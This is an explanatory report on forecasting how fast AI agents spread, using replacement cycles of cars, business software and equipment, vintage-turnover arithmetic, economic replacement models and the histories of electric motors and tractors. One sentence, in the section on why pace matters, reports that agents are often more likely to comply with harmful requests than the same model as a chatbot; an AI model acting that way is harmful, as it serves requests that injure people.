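# Forecasting the deployment of AI agents from equipment and software replacement cycles

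## What a replacement cycle is and why it might set the pace of AI agents

A replacement cycle is the typical time between one purchase or major upgrade of a durable product and the next. Cars, phones, office computers and accounting software all have one. Replacement cycles matter for forecasting the spread of AI because a good deal of AI comes built into such products.

Someone who drives an old sedan and wants lane centering usually has to buy another car. The feature continuously adjusts the steering to keep the car in its lane, according to *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. An office worker who reads one morning that a company has launched a chatbot can open a browser and be using it before lunch. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to Epoch AI's *After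 the ChatGPT Moment*. Car features spread much more slowly. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of a skidding car, first appeared in the United States on 1995 models, and Alexandra Mueller of the IIHS, in *Advanced driver assistance*, does not expect 95% of the cars on the road to have it before the 2030s. Comparing the first 100 million users of a website with nearly an entire fleet of cars overstates the gap, but it is still very large.

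### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software or machines, beyond answering questions. It might read an invoice, check it against the order and pay it, or drive a taxi across a city. Lane centering and plain chatbots aren't agents in this full sense, because lane centering does one narrow job and a plain chatbot stops once it has answered. But agents reach people by the same two routes as these products. An agent that drives a taxi needs a car with suitable sensors and controls, while one that handles invoices may need a particular release of an accounting program, or may need only a login.

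The platform is the durable product that carries the AI, such as a vehicle, business system, office suite or device. Its installed base is all the units in use at a given time, whatever their age. For American cars and light trucks, S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put the installed base at 289 million, compared with a little over 16 million registrations in 2024, or about one registration for every eighteen vehicles on the road. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecast 16.1 million sales for 2026, so the ratio is hardly changing.

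Americans are keeping their cars longer. In December 2026, a Toyota executive told journalists that the average American vehicle was now 13 years old, a record (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). The executive explained that many households are asking whether they can afford to replace their car at all. A replacement cycle is a habit that depends on price, and it gets longer when the price rises.

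An owner's replacement cycle differs from the average age of the fleet. A household that trades in its car every six years has a six-year cycle, but the car may stay in the fleet for another decade. The difference matters for forecasting because the number of cars with a feature rises only when new cars come with it or old ones are modified to add it. If our sedan driver gets lane centering by buying a used car that has it, the number of cars with lane centering stays the same.

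A vintage is all the units built or released in the same year, with that year's technology, and an installed base is made up of many vintages. Embodied technology is technology that people can get only by acquiring a new unit that contains it, so it spreads as new vintages replace old ones. The next section shows how to turn the rate of turnover into a curve of its spread with simple arithmetic.

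A retrofit breaks that link by adding a feature to units already in use, through a software update or a hardware kit. For lane centering, the company comma sells a $999 device that runs driving software called openpilot. *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* lists the compatible cars as of February 2026. The software controls a car by sending electronic steering, gas and brake commands that modern cars already accept, as *100+ million Miles driven* explains, so most older cars can't use it. An Acura ILX, for example, qualifies only if it left the factory with one of two equipment packages. Access to the feature therefore still depends on when a car was built, but the kit extends it to cars a few years older.

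Bundling means selling or supplying a new product as part of one the customer already buys, as when a software company adds an agent to its office suite at the next renewal. The opposite is stand-alone adoption, in which the customer makes a separate decision to use an AI product and doesn't change platforms, as the office worker did. Bundling can speed adoption by sparing the customer a purchase decision, but it can also delay the agent until the vendor's next release or the end of a contract.

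### The replacement hypothesis

The idea that replacement cycles govern the spread of agents comes in two strengths:

  1. Strong form: AI agents spread no faster than the platforms that carry them.

  2. Weak form: replacement sets the pace only where hardware, contracts or certification tie the AI to the platform.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that replacement cycles put a ceiling on how fast firms can adopt agents. If firms renew a certain kind of system every ten years, only about a tenth of them can acquire the agent in a given year, however good it is. Slower adoption would be consistent with the hypothesis, but faster adoption would count against it, and ChatGPT looks like a counterexample. A defender could answer that ChatGPT's platform was the web browser, which nearly every office worker already had, so the ceiling was close to 100% at launch. But some platform is always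 already in place, so a defender who chooses the platform after seeing the adoption figures can explain away any rate of adoption. To test the strong form, a forecaster has to name the platform before seeing those figures.

The weak form depends on what ties the agent to the newer product. A hardware tie is physical. For example, a car whose steering takes no electronic commands cannot have lane centering. With a contractual tie, the agent would run on the customer's current system, but the vendor offers it only in the newer edition, and the customer has paid for three more years of the older one. With a certification tie, a regulator or auditor has approved a specific configuration, of a medical device for instance, and changing it requires new approval. Some of these ties can be removed much faster than others. A vendor can waive a contract term in an afternoon, and a regulator can amend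 a rule in a year or several, but replacing the steering gear in a hundred million cars would take longer.

An agent can also become tied to a replacement cycle after a firm buys it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when a firm should commit to AI, allows for an early deployment that keeps working but captures only part of later progress at the frontier, because upgrading is costly and may involve re-engineering, a new vendor, redesigned work or repaired controls. A highly modular system captures more of that progress. Where upgrading is expensive, the agent has become a platform with its own replacement cycle, even if nothing delayed its purchase.

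### Two rival explanations

A rival view holds that agents need no new platform because they work through the software people already have. An agent can read a screen, click buttons, fill in forms, or send requests through the interfaces that programs already offer to other programs. On this view, an agent can operate a fifteen-year-old accounting system because a clerk can. The age of a firm's equipment would then be of almost no use in forecasting adoption, which would depend on price, quality and trust. Firms with old systems might even adopt agents sooner than others, since an agent that can work with the old system removes one reason to replace it.

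The other rival explanation is that agents may spread slowly because of organisational change, not equipment. A firm has to choose which tasks to hand over, rewrite its procedures, train people and settle who answers for mistakes, which takes time whether the software is new or old. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues more generally that technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment are distinct stages, and that computing transformed work only through decades of investment, integration and reorganisation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists institutional and organisational frictions, alongside the cost and the work of connecting systems, among the things that could slow AI even if its abilities advance rapidly. The research reviewed in *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence*,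 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), stresses "digital readiness" and, in many studies though not all, cost. Digital readiness makes the explanations hard to tell apart, since a firm that is not ready may lack the systems, the skills or both. A cleaner test is to compare two firms running the same release of the same program, because if one uses agents years before the other, equipment cannot be the reason.

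### Available, installed, switched on, used

Testing any of these claims requires a clear definition of "spread." Published figures on AI adoption can refer to any of four stages, and the numbers usually differ widely between stages. For example, suppose a company whose accounting program has 10 million users announces an agent that files expense claims.

| Stage | Who counts | Who usually decides | Invented example |
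|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Everyone who could get the feature | The vendor | 10,000,000 |
| Installed | Those whose own copy contains it | Whoever buys or upgrades the platform | 4,000,000 |
| Switched on | Those for whom it is active | An administrator, or the user | 1,500,000 |
| Used | Those who had it do some work last month | The user | 300,000 |

The press release gives the largest figure, 10 million people. But 6 million of them work for employers that have not moved to the new release. The other 4 million have the agent installed, but 2.5 million of them work for companies whose administrators have left it off, perhaps pending legal review. The activation rate (the share of people or firms with a feature installed who switch it on) is therefore 37.5%. Of the 1.5 million people who could now hand over their expense claims, 300,000 do, and the rest still file them by hand. A company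 could truthfully report adoption as 100%, 40%, 15% or 3%, depending on whether it counts people who have access to the new release, have the agent installed, have it switched on or use it. Counting users only among people who have the agent switched on gives a more flattering 20%.

The replacement cycle directly affects only one of these steps, the one from available to installed. Suppose the company sends the agent to all 10 million users in a software update, so that no one has to wait for a replacement. If the same fractions switch it on and use it, the number using the agent rises from 300,000 to 750,000, and more than nine in ten still do not use it. The increase would probably be smaller, because the employers that upgraded early are likely to be the keener ones.

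Real figures show the same gaps. According to the IIHS, more than half of the new car models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, meaning lane centering combined with automatic speed control, as an option or as standard. That share doesn't measure how many cars on the road have partial automation, because buyers can decline an option and most cars on the road are older than the models on sale.

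Installed safety features are not always switched on. Mueller cites observations of over 2,000 vehicles that came into the dealerships of six carmakers in 2023. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of them. Among the vehicles that had a lane departure warning but no system to steer the car back, the warning was on in only 57%. Annoyance probably explains part of the difference, since an earlier study found that lane systems that vibrate were more likely to be on than those that beep.

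Surveys of AI agents often don't separate the last stage from earlier ones. The OECD cites a survey of users of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, in which nearly half of respondents "use them or plan to do so". That figure combines people who rely on agents every day with people who have not yet used one. The OECD cautions that adoption should not be confused with maturity.

### Why the pace matters

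The speed of AI adoption can affect jobs even if the amount of work that AI eventually takes over stays the same. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which displaced workers pass through a retraining system that can handle only so many at once. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. The faster path lengthens the queue for retraining and sends retrained workers into their new sector at around the same time, which temporarily pushes down wages there. As a result, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% on the slower path to 26% on the faster one. The 26% depends on an assumed retraining capacity, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size.

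Safety rules often apply only to new units, so they take full effect only as old units are replaced. In 2024 the American road safety regulator finalised a rule requiring automatic braking on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029, and it is now seeking to move the deadline to 2031. Mueller's stability control example suggests that it will then take decades for nearly every car to have the feature. Software that updates itself avoids this delay, so both fixes and faults reach everyone within days.

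Oversight of agents is still immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common, in an ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. It also notes that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same underlying model used as a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues point out that slower adoption would give workers and policymakers more time to adapt. A regulator can count on that time only where something actually slows adoption.

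## How to calculate the spread of a technology from turnover

If a technology comes only inside new units of a platform, a forecaster can estimate how fast it will spread by counting units. This requires knowing how many units people bought in each past year, how long units last, and what share of new units included the technology.

### Counting by vintage

Take the units that are a years old in year t. Buyers acquired N(t−a) of them. A fraction s(a) is still in use, and a fraction f(t−a) came with the feature. Multiplying the three gives the number of units of that age that have the feature today. Adding up every age, and dividing by all the units in use, gives the installed share S:

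S(t) = Σ N(t−a)·s(a)·f(t−a) ÷ Σ N(t−a)·s(a)

The survival curve s starts at 1 for new units and falls towards zero as they age. The fitment rate f can change from one vintage to the next.

For example, a courier firm might buy 100 vans a year and keep each for exactly three years. None of the vans it bought two years ago have lane centering, half of last year's do, and all of this year's do. The feature is therefore in 150 of the firm's 300 vans, an installed share of 50%, even though the fitment rate has reached 100%.

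The formula assumes that a unit never gains or loses the feature after its sale, and that units with the feature last as long as units without it. Retrofits violate the first assumption. The second is usually harmless, though a feature that prevents crashes should keep cars that have it on the road a little longer.

### The American car fleet

Registrations of 16 million on a fleet of 289 million give a turnover rate of 5.5% a year. S&P Global Mobility estimated that 4.5% of vehicles, or about 13 million, are scrapped each year, and the remaining 3 million registrations enlarged the fleet. The 5.5% is the right rate for calculating the spread of a technology, because a new car changes the mix of the fleet whether it replaces an old car or adds to the total. Mobility Global does not expect sales to regain their pre-pandemic level this decade, so the rate is unlikely to rise much before 2030.

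Suppose every new car sold from today has a certain feature, and the fleet stays at 289 million. How fast the feature spreads depends on which cars are scrapped. If the oldest cars are always scrapped first, every scrapped car lacks the feature, and the share of cars with it rises by 5.5 percentage points a year. Half the fleet has the feature after about 9 years and 90% after about 16. If scrapping were random, some of the scrapped cars would be new ones that already had the feature. The share of cars without it would then fall by 5.5% of its current value each year, and the feature would take about 12 years to reach half the fleet and about 40 to reach 90%.

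The average age of the fleet falls roughly midway between these extremes. If every car lasted exactly 18 years (289 million divided by 16 million), ages would be spread evenly from 0 to 18 and the average would be 9. Under random scrapping, the average would be about 18. The measured average is 13. The share of vehicles between 6 and 14 years old is also roughly midway. It was nearly 38% in 2024, according to S&P Global Mobility, compared with 50% under the oldest-first rule and about 28% under the random rule.

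A simple hypothetical survival curve fits these figures fairly well. In it, no car leaves the fleet before it is six years old, and about one in twelve of the remaining cars leaves each year after that. The average life is still 18 years, and the average age of cars in the fleet is 13.

| Which cars leave | Average age of fleet | Half have the feature | 90% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 9 years | 9 years | 16 years |
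| None before 6 years, then one in twelve a year | 13 years | 9.5 years | 29 years |
| At random | 18 years | 12 years | 40 years |

The survival curve has little effect on the date when half the fleet has the feature, but a large effect on the date when 90% does. A forecaster who knows only the turnover rate can therefore make useful estimates for the first half of the spread but can say very little about the last tenth.

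These dates assume a fleet of constant size. If the fleet keeps growing by 3 million vehicles a year while registrations stay at 16 million, the technology would take 10 years to reach half the fleet if the oldest vehicles are scrapped first, and about 13 if vehicles are scrapped at random. A fall in sales would cause a longer delay. Rubin (2026), in *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S*, reports that the average new vehicle now costs a record of over $51,000 and that some buyers are taking longer loans to pay for it. If such prices cut registrations to 14 million a year, reaching half the fleet under random scrapping would take 14 years instead of 12.

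Average vehicle age also varies widely by vehicle type and country. S&P Global Mobility put the average American passenger car at 14.5 years, the average light truck at 11.9 and the average battery-electric vehicle at 3.7. S&P Global Mobility's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026) forecasts that the average age in Europe will pass 14 years in 2026 and reach 16 by 2034. The average Chinese car is under 7 years old, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026). A fleet can be young because owners replace their cars quickly or because many of them are first-time buyers. Either way, recent vintages make up a large share of the fleet, so the reason doesn't matter for the spread of a new feature.

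### A slow rise in fitment

Carmakers rarely put a feature on every model at once. If every new car had the feature from the start, half the American fleet would have it after 9 years if the oldest cars were scrapped first, or 12 years if cars were scrapped at random. If the share of new cars with the feature instead rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over ten years, those times become 14 and 17 years. With a twenty-year rise, they become 19 and 23 years. A steady rise generally adds about half its own length to the time needed to reach half the fleet. This partly explains why electronic stability control is taking decades to reach nearly every car.

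A feature's spread is held back more when its share of new cars levels off than when that share rises slowly. If 60% of new cars have the feature every year, permanently, because the other buyers decline the option, the share of all cars with it can never pass 60%. Reaching 50% takes 15 years if the oldest cars leave the fleet first, and 31 years if cars leave at random.

### Adding retrofits and stand-alone adoption

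Two more routes to the feature fit into a single equation for the yearly change in the installed share:

dS/dt = (d·f + r + b)·(1 − S)

The turnover rate is d and the fitment rate is f, so d·f is the share of units that owners replace each year with one that has the feature. The retrofit rate r is the share of units without the feature that gain it each year by retrofit, and the stand-alone rate b is the share of people without it who adopt it on its own each year. The rates d·f, r and b apply only to the share of the market that still lacks the technology, 1 − S. If no one has the technology at the start, half the market has it after 0.693 ÷ (d·f + r + b) years.

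With d at 5.5%, f at 1 and replacement as the only route, half the units have the feature after 12.6 years. This is a few months more than the 12 years above because the equation treats replacement as continuous rather than yearly. Adding a retrofit rate of 20% a year shortens the time to 2.7 years. Replacement then accounts for only about a fifth of the units that gain the feature (5.5 out of 25.5), so even a large error in the turnover rate would change the forecast only slightly.

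That fraction, d·f ÷ (d·f + r + b), measures how much the replacement cycle matters in a given case. The strong form of the replacement hypothesis is, in effect, that r and b are close to zero. The weak form is that they are close to zero only where something ties the technology to the newer platform.

The equation assumes that scrapping is random and that nobody who has the feature ever goes back to a unit without it. Even with fitment fixed at 60%, the predicted share therefore climbs to 100% eventually, which is right for owners who insist on the feature once they have had it. For owners who don't care, the replacement term should be d·(f − S), which stops raising the share at 60%. The equation also assumes constant rates, but r usually falls over time because the keenest owners retrofit first.

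### When only recent vintages qualify

Most retrofits, like the openpilot kit, work only on fairly recent units. If E is the share of the installed base that could take the retrofit, the retrofit term is r·(E − S), because owners of ineligible units have to wait until they replace them, and retrofits cannot raise the installed share above E.

The technology spreads much more slowly when only newer cars can be retrofitted. Suppose the 20% retrofit rate applies only to American cars up to five years old when the kit comes out, about a quarter of the fleet under random scrapping, and every later car has the feature from the factory. Half the fleet then has the feature after a little over eight years, compared with 2.7 years when every car qualified. Adoption rises quickly while owners of eligible cars buy the kit, then slows to the pace of turnover. A trend line fitted to the first two years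 would badly overestimate later adoption.

### Counting use instead of units

A car that sits in a garage counts as much in S as a taxi. Multiplying each vintage in both sums by m(a), the average use of a unit at age a, gives the share of driving done with a feature. Newer cars tend to cover more miles, so the share of miles exceeds the share of cars. If cars under nine years old made up half the fleet and each drove twice as far as older ones, a feature on only those cars would be present for two-thirds of the miles.

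Weighting matters even more with business software, where the unit is a company. If a tenth of companies employ half the workers and those companies upgrade first, 10% adoption by companies is 50% adoption by workers. If they upgrade last, half the workforce could still lack the agent when the other 90% of companies have it.

### Why owners replace when they do

The arrival of AI may change when owners decide to get rid of their cars, engines and servers, which would change the platform's survival curve that we have treated as fixed so far.

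Economists have studied this in vintage capital models, in which each year's machines embody that year's technology. Robert Solow developed the classic versions, which use the two scrapping rules above. In his 1960 model, equipment wears away at a constant yearly rate, as in random scrapping, and in his 1962 model it has a fixed lifetime, as in oldest first. The owner has no choice in either model, but *The replacement problem* (Cooley, Greenwood and Yorukoglu, 1997) made replacement a decision.

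The firm in the model runs a fixed number of plants. Each period, it compares the present value of the profits a plant would earn with new equipment to the value of keeping the old equipment for at least another period. It replaces the old equipment when the first value exceeds the second by more than the price of the new equipment after tax breaks. This can happen while the old machines still work, because wages rise as the economy becomes more productive, which shrinks the profit from old machines until replacing them is worth the price.

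Taxes therefore affect the replacement cycle. Cooley and colleagues ran the model with approximate American tax rules for 1960 and for 1985, when the rules were more generous to investment. The average age of equipment in the model was 13.6 years under the 1960 rules and 11.8 under the 1985 rules. The actual average fell somewhat more, from 13.9 to 11.4 years. That is a decent match for a change in taxes alone, though many other things changed between those years.

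The result means that last decade's turnover rate may be too low for forecasting the spread of AI agents. Owners will replace sooner if a valuable agent comes only with a new platform, but not if it also runs on the old one, because then they gain its value without replacing. The model assumes that all progress comes in new equipment and that owners foresee prices and taxes correctly, which is probably unrealistic for most buyers of business software.

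*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) estimated how much more productive new vintages were than old ones for 19 technologies in 21 industrialised countries between 1870 and 1998. New vintages of computers, robots, planes, electricity and steel were significantly more productive, but the gains differed substantially between technologies. A replacement rate from one platform is therefore a poor guide to another.

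Replacement by individual owners is also much more uneven than the averages. In a study of 13,000 American plants by Doms and Dunne, cited by Cooley and colleagues, a typical plant made a quarter of its investment over 17 years in a single year, and about half of it in three. A steady 5.5% makes sense for millions of car owners, but in an industry with a dozen large firms, nothing may happen for four years, and then three may replace everything at once.

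### Rust's bus engines

John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) shows how to estimate replacement decisions from records of what an owner did. It uses records from the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, where the maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace each bus's engine. A high-mileage engine costs more to maintain and is more likely to fail on the road. Replacing it costs a lot now but resets the mileage to zero.

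Rust modelled Zurcher as deciding every month whether to replace each bus's engine, taking later months into account. Zurcher knew things that were not in the records, such as what a mechanic had said about a particular engine, so the model gives a probability of replacement instead of a fixed mileage cut-off. If Δ(x) is the value of replacing at mileage x minus the value of keeping, the chance of replacement that month is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ(x)). Rust used ten years of monthly data on 104 buses to find the costs that best explained Zurcher's replacements.

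This gives a survival curve between the two extremes, since the chance of replacement rises with wear but the timing also depends on unrecorded circumstances. It also lets a forecaster estimate the effect of a new benefit. When Δ is −4, the monthly chance of replacement is 1.8%. A benefit that raised Δ to −3 would raise the chance to 4.7%, so a modest gain can more than double replacement among owners who were not close to replacing.

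Rust's model assumes that a new engine is no better than the old one was when new, which limits its use for AI. A forecaster would have to add the agent's value to Δ, and old replacement records don't contain that information. The records would still help show how strongly owners respond to cost.

### Waiting for a better version

Faster progress can also slow purchases. Suppose a firm plans ten years ahead and can buy a system worth $100,000 a year more to it than its present one. Buying today brings $1 million over the ten years. Waiting a year brings nothing in the first year, then nine years of a better version. Ignoring interest and assuming the price stays the same, waiting is better if next year's version brings at least 11% more per year than today's. For a phone that the owner will keep for three years, the improvement would have to be 50%. Buyers therefore have reason to wait mostly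 when a platform is long-lived and they can't upgrade it later. If the vendor sends every improvement to existing customers, this reason to wait goes away.

The firm will eventually replace its old system, because the gap between that system and the newest one widens every year, which raises the cost of waiting another year. A forecaster should expect longer intervals between purchases and a larger improvement at each one.

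Adoption costs also delay replacement. *Adoption Costs, Age of Capital and Technological Substitution* (Martinez, 2002) models firms that need extra workers for the first few years of a new machine's life. In one numerical example, with 20% more labour for three years, it was best to keep a machine for 11.25 years. Setting the extra labour to zero in the same equation gives about 9.2 years. The paper also lets the extra labour rise with the pace of technical progress. Faster progress then makes old machines obsolete sooner but new ones harder to introduce, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the current fast progress in AI will lead owners to replace faster.

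Falling prices spread a firm's purchases out over time. Jovanovic and Yatsenko (2010), in *Investment in vintage capital*, describe a firm that buys first for the tasks where a technology helps most, then waits for a lower price before extending it to the rest. If the price falls steadily, adoption within the firm starts fast and then slows, without the slow start of an S-shaped curve. Their own model does produce an S-shaped curve, but only if old and new equipment work better together than apart and firms take time to learn the new technology.

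A technology can take a long time to spread within a firm. Jovanovic and Yatsenko cite Edwin Mansfield's finding that American railways took between three and more than 14 years to go from 10% to 90% use of diesel locomotives, with a median of 8 to 10 years. If a survey counts a firm as an adopter once it has bought one unit, the adoption rate it reports would be years ahead of the technology's share of installed equipment.

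### Parts that age at different speeds

A platform often consists of several parts with different lifetimes, such as a server, the program that runs on it and the staff's knowledge of both. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (Boyan Jovanovic and Dmitriy Stolyarov, 2000) shows that it can make sense for a firm to upgrade two such parts at different times, even when each is of little use without the other. Each upgrade has a fixed cost, so if one part is expensive to replace and the other is cheap, always replacing them together would mean paying the larger cost too often.

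An agent can spread more slowly if it needs new versions of two parts, such as software and servers. If firms replace their software every five years and their servers every eight, then three years after both new versions appear, 60% of firms have the new software and 37.5% have the new servers. If the two replacement dates are unrelated, only 22.5% have both, so a forecast based on the software cycle alone would be about 2.7 times the correct figure. This calculation assumes that replacement dates are spread evenly and that firms do not bring the second purchase forward to get the agent, though some surely would.

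Long-lived parts can also lead firms to keep investing in old technology. *A Simple Explanation for Investment in Obsolete Technologies* (Aruga, 2007) reports that railways kept buying steam locomotives for more than 20 years after the first commercial demonstration of a diesel in 1924. Aruga's explanation is that a firm with a long-lived asset tied to the old technology may do best to keep buying short-lived parts for it. Similarly, a person whose disc drive fails might replace only the drive because the rest of the computer is set up as they like it.

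In Aruga's model, the firm stops buying parts for old systems and puts all new spending into the latest technology when technology improves faster than a threshold. The threshold is the long-lived part's share of output multiplied by the difference between the two parts' rates of wear. If the long-lived part accounts for a fifth of output and loses 5% a year, while the short-lived part loses 25%, the threshold is 4% a year. An agent that plugs into an old accounting system is a short-lived part of this sort, so slow improvement in accounting systems favours agents sold for old ones. Faster improvement could move spending to new systems rather abruptly. The threshold is derived for a steady state with perfect foresight, so it is better evidence that such a switch can occur than of when it will.

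### Replacement echoes

Purchases that bunch together tend to bunch again one machine lifetime later. Boucekkine, Germain and Licandro analysed these replacement echoes in a 1997 model. As Martinez describes it, each year's purchases in the model equal those made one machine lifetime earlier, and this pattern repeats indefinitely. The result depends on all machines having the same lifetime and on owners not wanting to smooth their spending.

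Martinez's adoption costs make the echo fade. With the 20% extra labour from the earlier example, five-sixths of a wave returns when its machines wear out. The other sixth returns after three years, when the extra workers finish installing the first wave and can staff new machines. The pattern is irregular for a while and then settles to a constant level.

Variation in lifetimes also blurs the echoes of past sales. New vehicle registrations in America were high from 2015 to 2019 and then stayed below 16 million a year until 2024. If every vehicle lasted exactly 18 years, replacement would be strong from 2033 to 2037 and weak for several years after. With lifetimes as spread out as the fleet's average age suggests, most of that variation would disappear.

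Echoes should be stronger in business software, where a deadline can make thousands of firms buy at once. Suppose firms replace a system every ten years and 60% of them bought in a two-year wave that has just ended. An agent that comes only with the next version can reach at most 40% of firms in the next eight years, compared with 80% if purchases were evenly spread. The other 60% would follow in the two years after that. If the agent had come out just before the wave, it would have reached those 60% during the wave. The average turnover rate is 10% a year in all these cases, so a forecaster also needs to know when the last wave of purchases was.

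## Electric motors, tractors and telephone exchanges

Electric motors, farm tractors and automatic telephone exchanges were all durable equipment, and each took decades to spread. The long life of the old equipment explains only part of the delay in all three cases. Buyers also waited for the new technology to suit their work, and many kept buying the old kind in the meantime.

### Electric motors in factories

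In most American factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter rods called countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this system in three steps.

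In electric line shaft drive, a motor replaced the steam engine and little else changed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The conversion was fairly easy because only the power source was new, but the mill kept its old layout and most of its old problems.

Group drive gave each department its own motor and a short line shaft. A firm could then run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of the product, so even a 25% cut saved less than 1% of total cost.

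Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor could be smaller because some of its machines would be idle. The main benefit was higher output, because managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and overhead cranes could travel through the space that shafts and belts had filled. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories with electric drive often made 20 to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. That figure came from manufacturers who chose to present their results to engineering societies, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

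Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. In his 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economist Paul David used its slow spread to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. The table combines Devine's figures for the motors' share with those for total capacity, in millions of horsepower.

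| Year | Total capacity | Motors' share | Electric motors | Everything else | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | under 0.5 | over 9.4 | 146 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 | 167 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 | 187 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added slightly more steam and water drive than electric drive, much as railways kept buying steam locomotives after the diesel appeared. Over the next ten years, electric motors' share of capacity more than doubled, while other capacity hardly changed. Industry's growth, which raised total capacity by 4.7% a year, accounted for nearly all of the increase in share. In a stagnant industry, motors could have gained share only as owners scrapped their engines. The older capacity did not fall substantially until the 1920s.

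These are net figures, so some firms may have scrapped engines while others bought them. Horsepower also overstates how many machines ran on electricity, since a factory that switched to unit drive needed several times the motor capacity to run the same machines.

Existing plants delayed the change because few manufacturers would write off equipment that still worked. Electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms putting up new buildings, because those firms could plan the whole factory around unit drive. The other delays had little to do with the age of the plant. Toolmakers had built their machines to run off belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive. Public electricity supply was also immature. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on power that manufacturers generated themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied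 57%.

Utilities could speed up the conversion of old plants. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. The company was trying to raise the retrofit rate r in the turnover equation by paying the customer's adoption costs.

Output per hour worked rose by 12% from 1909 to 1919 and by 72% in the following decade, more than 35 years after the first factory motors. Devine attributes part of this acceleration to unit drive, which became the most common method only after the First World War. The timing fits, but nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. Much else also changed in American manufacturing in the 1920s, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 72% rise was due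 to unit drive.

### Tractors and horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, according to Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. Tractors replaced most of them, and cars replaced some. The lifespan of a horse can't explain why this took forty years, because even if every animal had worked for twenty years, the herd of 1920 would have been gone by 1940. Farmers went on investing in horses while the total fell. In the turnover equation, d was high enough for a much faster change, but f was low because many farmers who replaced a horse chose another horse.

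After inflation, tractors cost about as little in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought them much faster. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers had good reasons to buy slowly at first, whereas most earlier studies concluded that they had been too slow. First, working with horses took more labour, but farm labour was cheap for a long time. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Second, tractors improved. An index of their quality, estimated from the prices and features of nearly every model sold, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average real price rose only modestly.

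To test the explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model with no barriers to adoption. Farmers can rent any machine, animal or piece of land, so they don't need wealth or a large farm to use a tractor. Each year they choose the most profitable mix at that year's prices and wages. The model tracks the actual number of tractors closely from 1910 to 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe.

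The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the model's parameters were chosen to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. The real test is the path between those years. The model does well there for tractors, but after 1940 the number of horses falls much faster in the model than it did in reality. One plausible reason is that a farmer with healthy horses may keep using them even when it would make no sense to buy new ones. The model leaves out this delay because it assumes a perfect rental market.

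A rival explanation is farm size. A tractor pays off only if the farm has enough land to spread the cost over. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929 a tractor made sense on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, but only about half of those farms had one, which she attributed to a shortage of credit. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, collects the objections to the farm-size explanation. Farmers shared tractors or hired a neighbour who had one, so a small farm didn't need its own. Roughly 80% of Midwestern farms had a car at the time and only 25% had a tractor, so many farmers could evidently afford a large machine. Adoption also partly determined farm size, since some farmers took on more land after getting a tractor.

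Gross's own explanation is the machine's design. The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, was the first tractor to be a real commercial success. It sat low and had wheels a fixed distance apart, so it could plough a wheat field but could not weed between rows of growing corn without crushing them. A 1922 study found that such tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the jobs it couldn't do, and five or six horses could work the whole farm, so buying a tractor would have let the farmer sell perhaps one horse.

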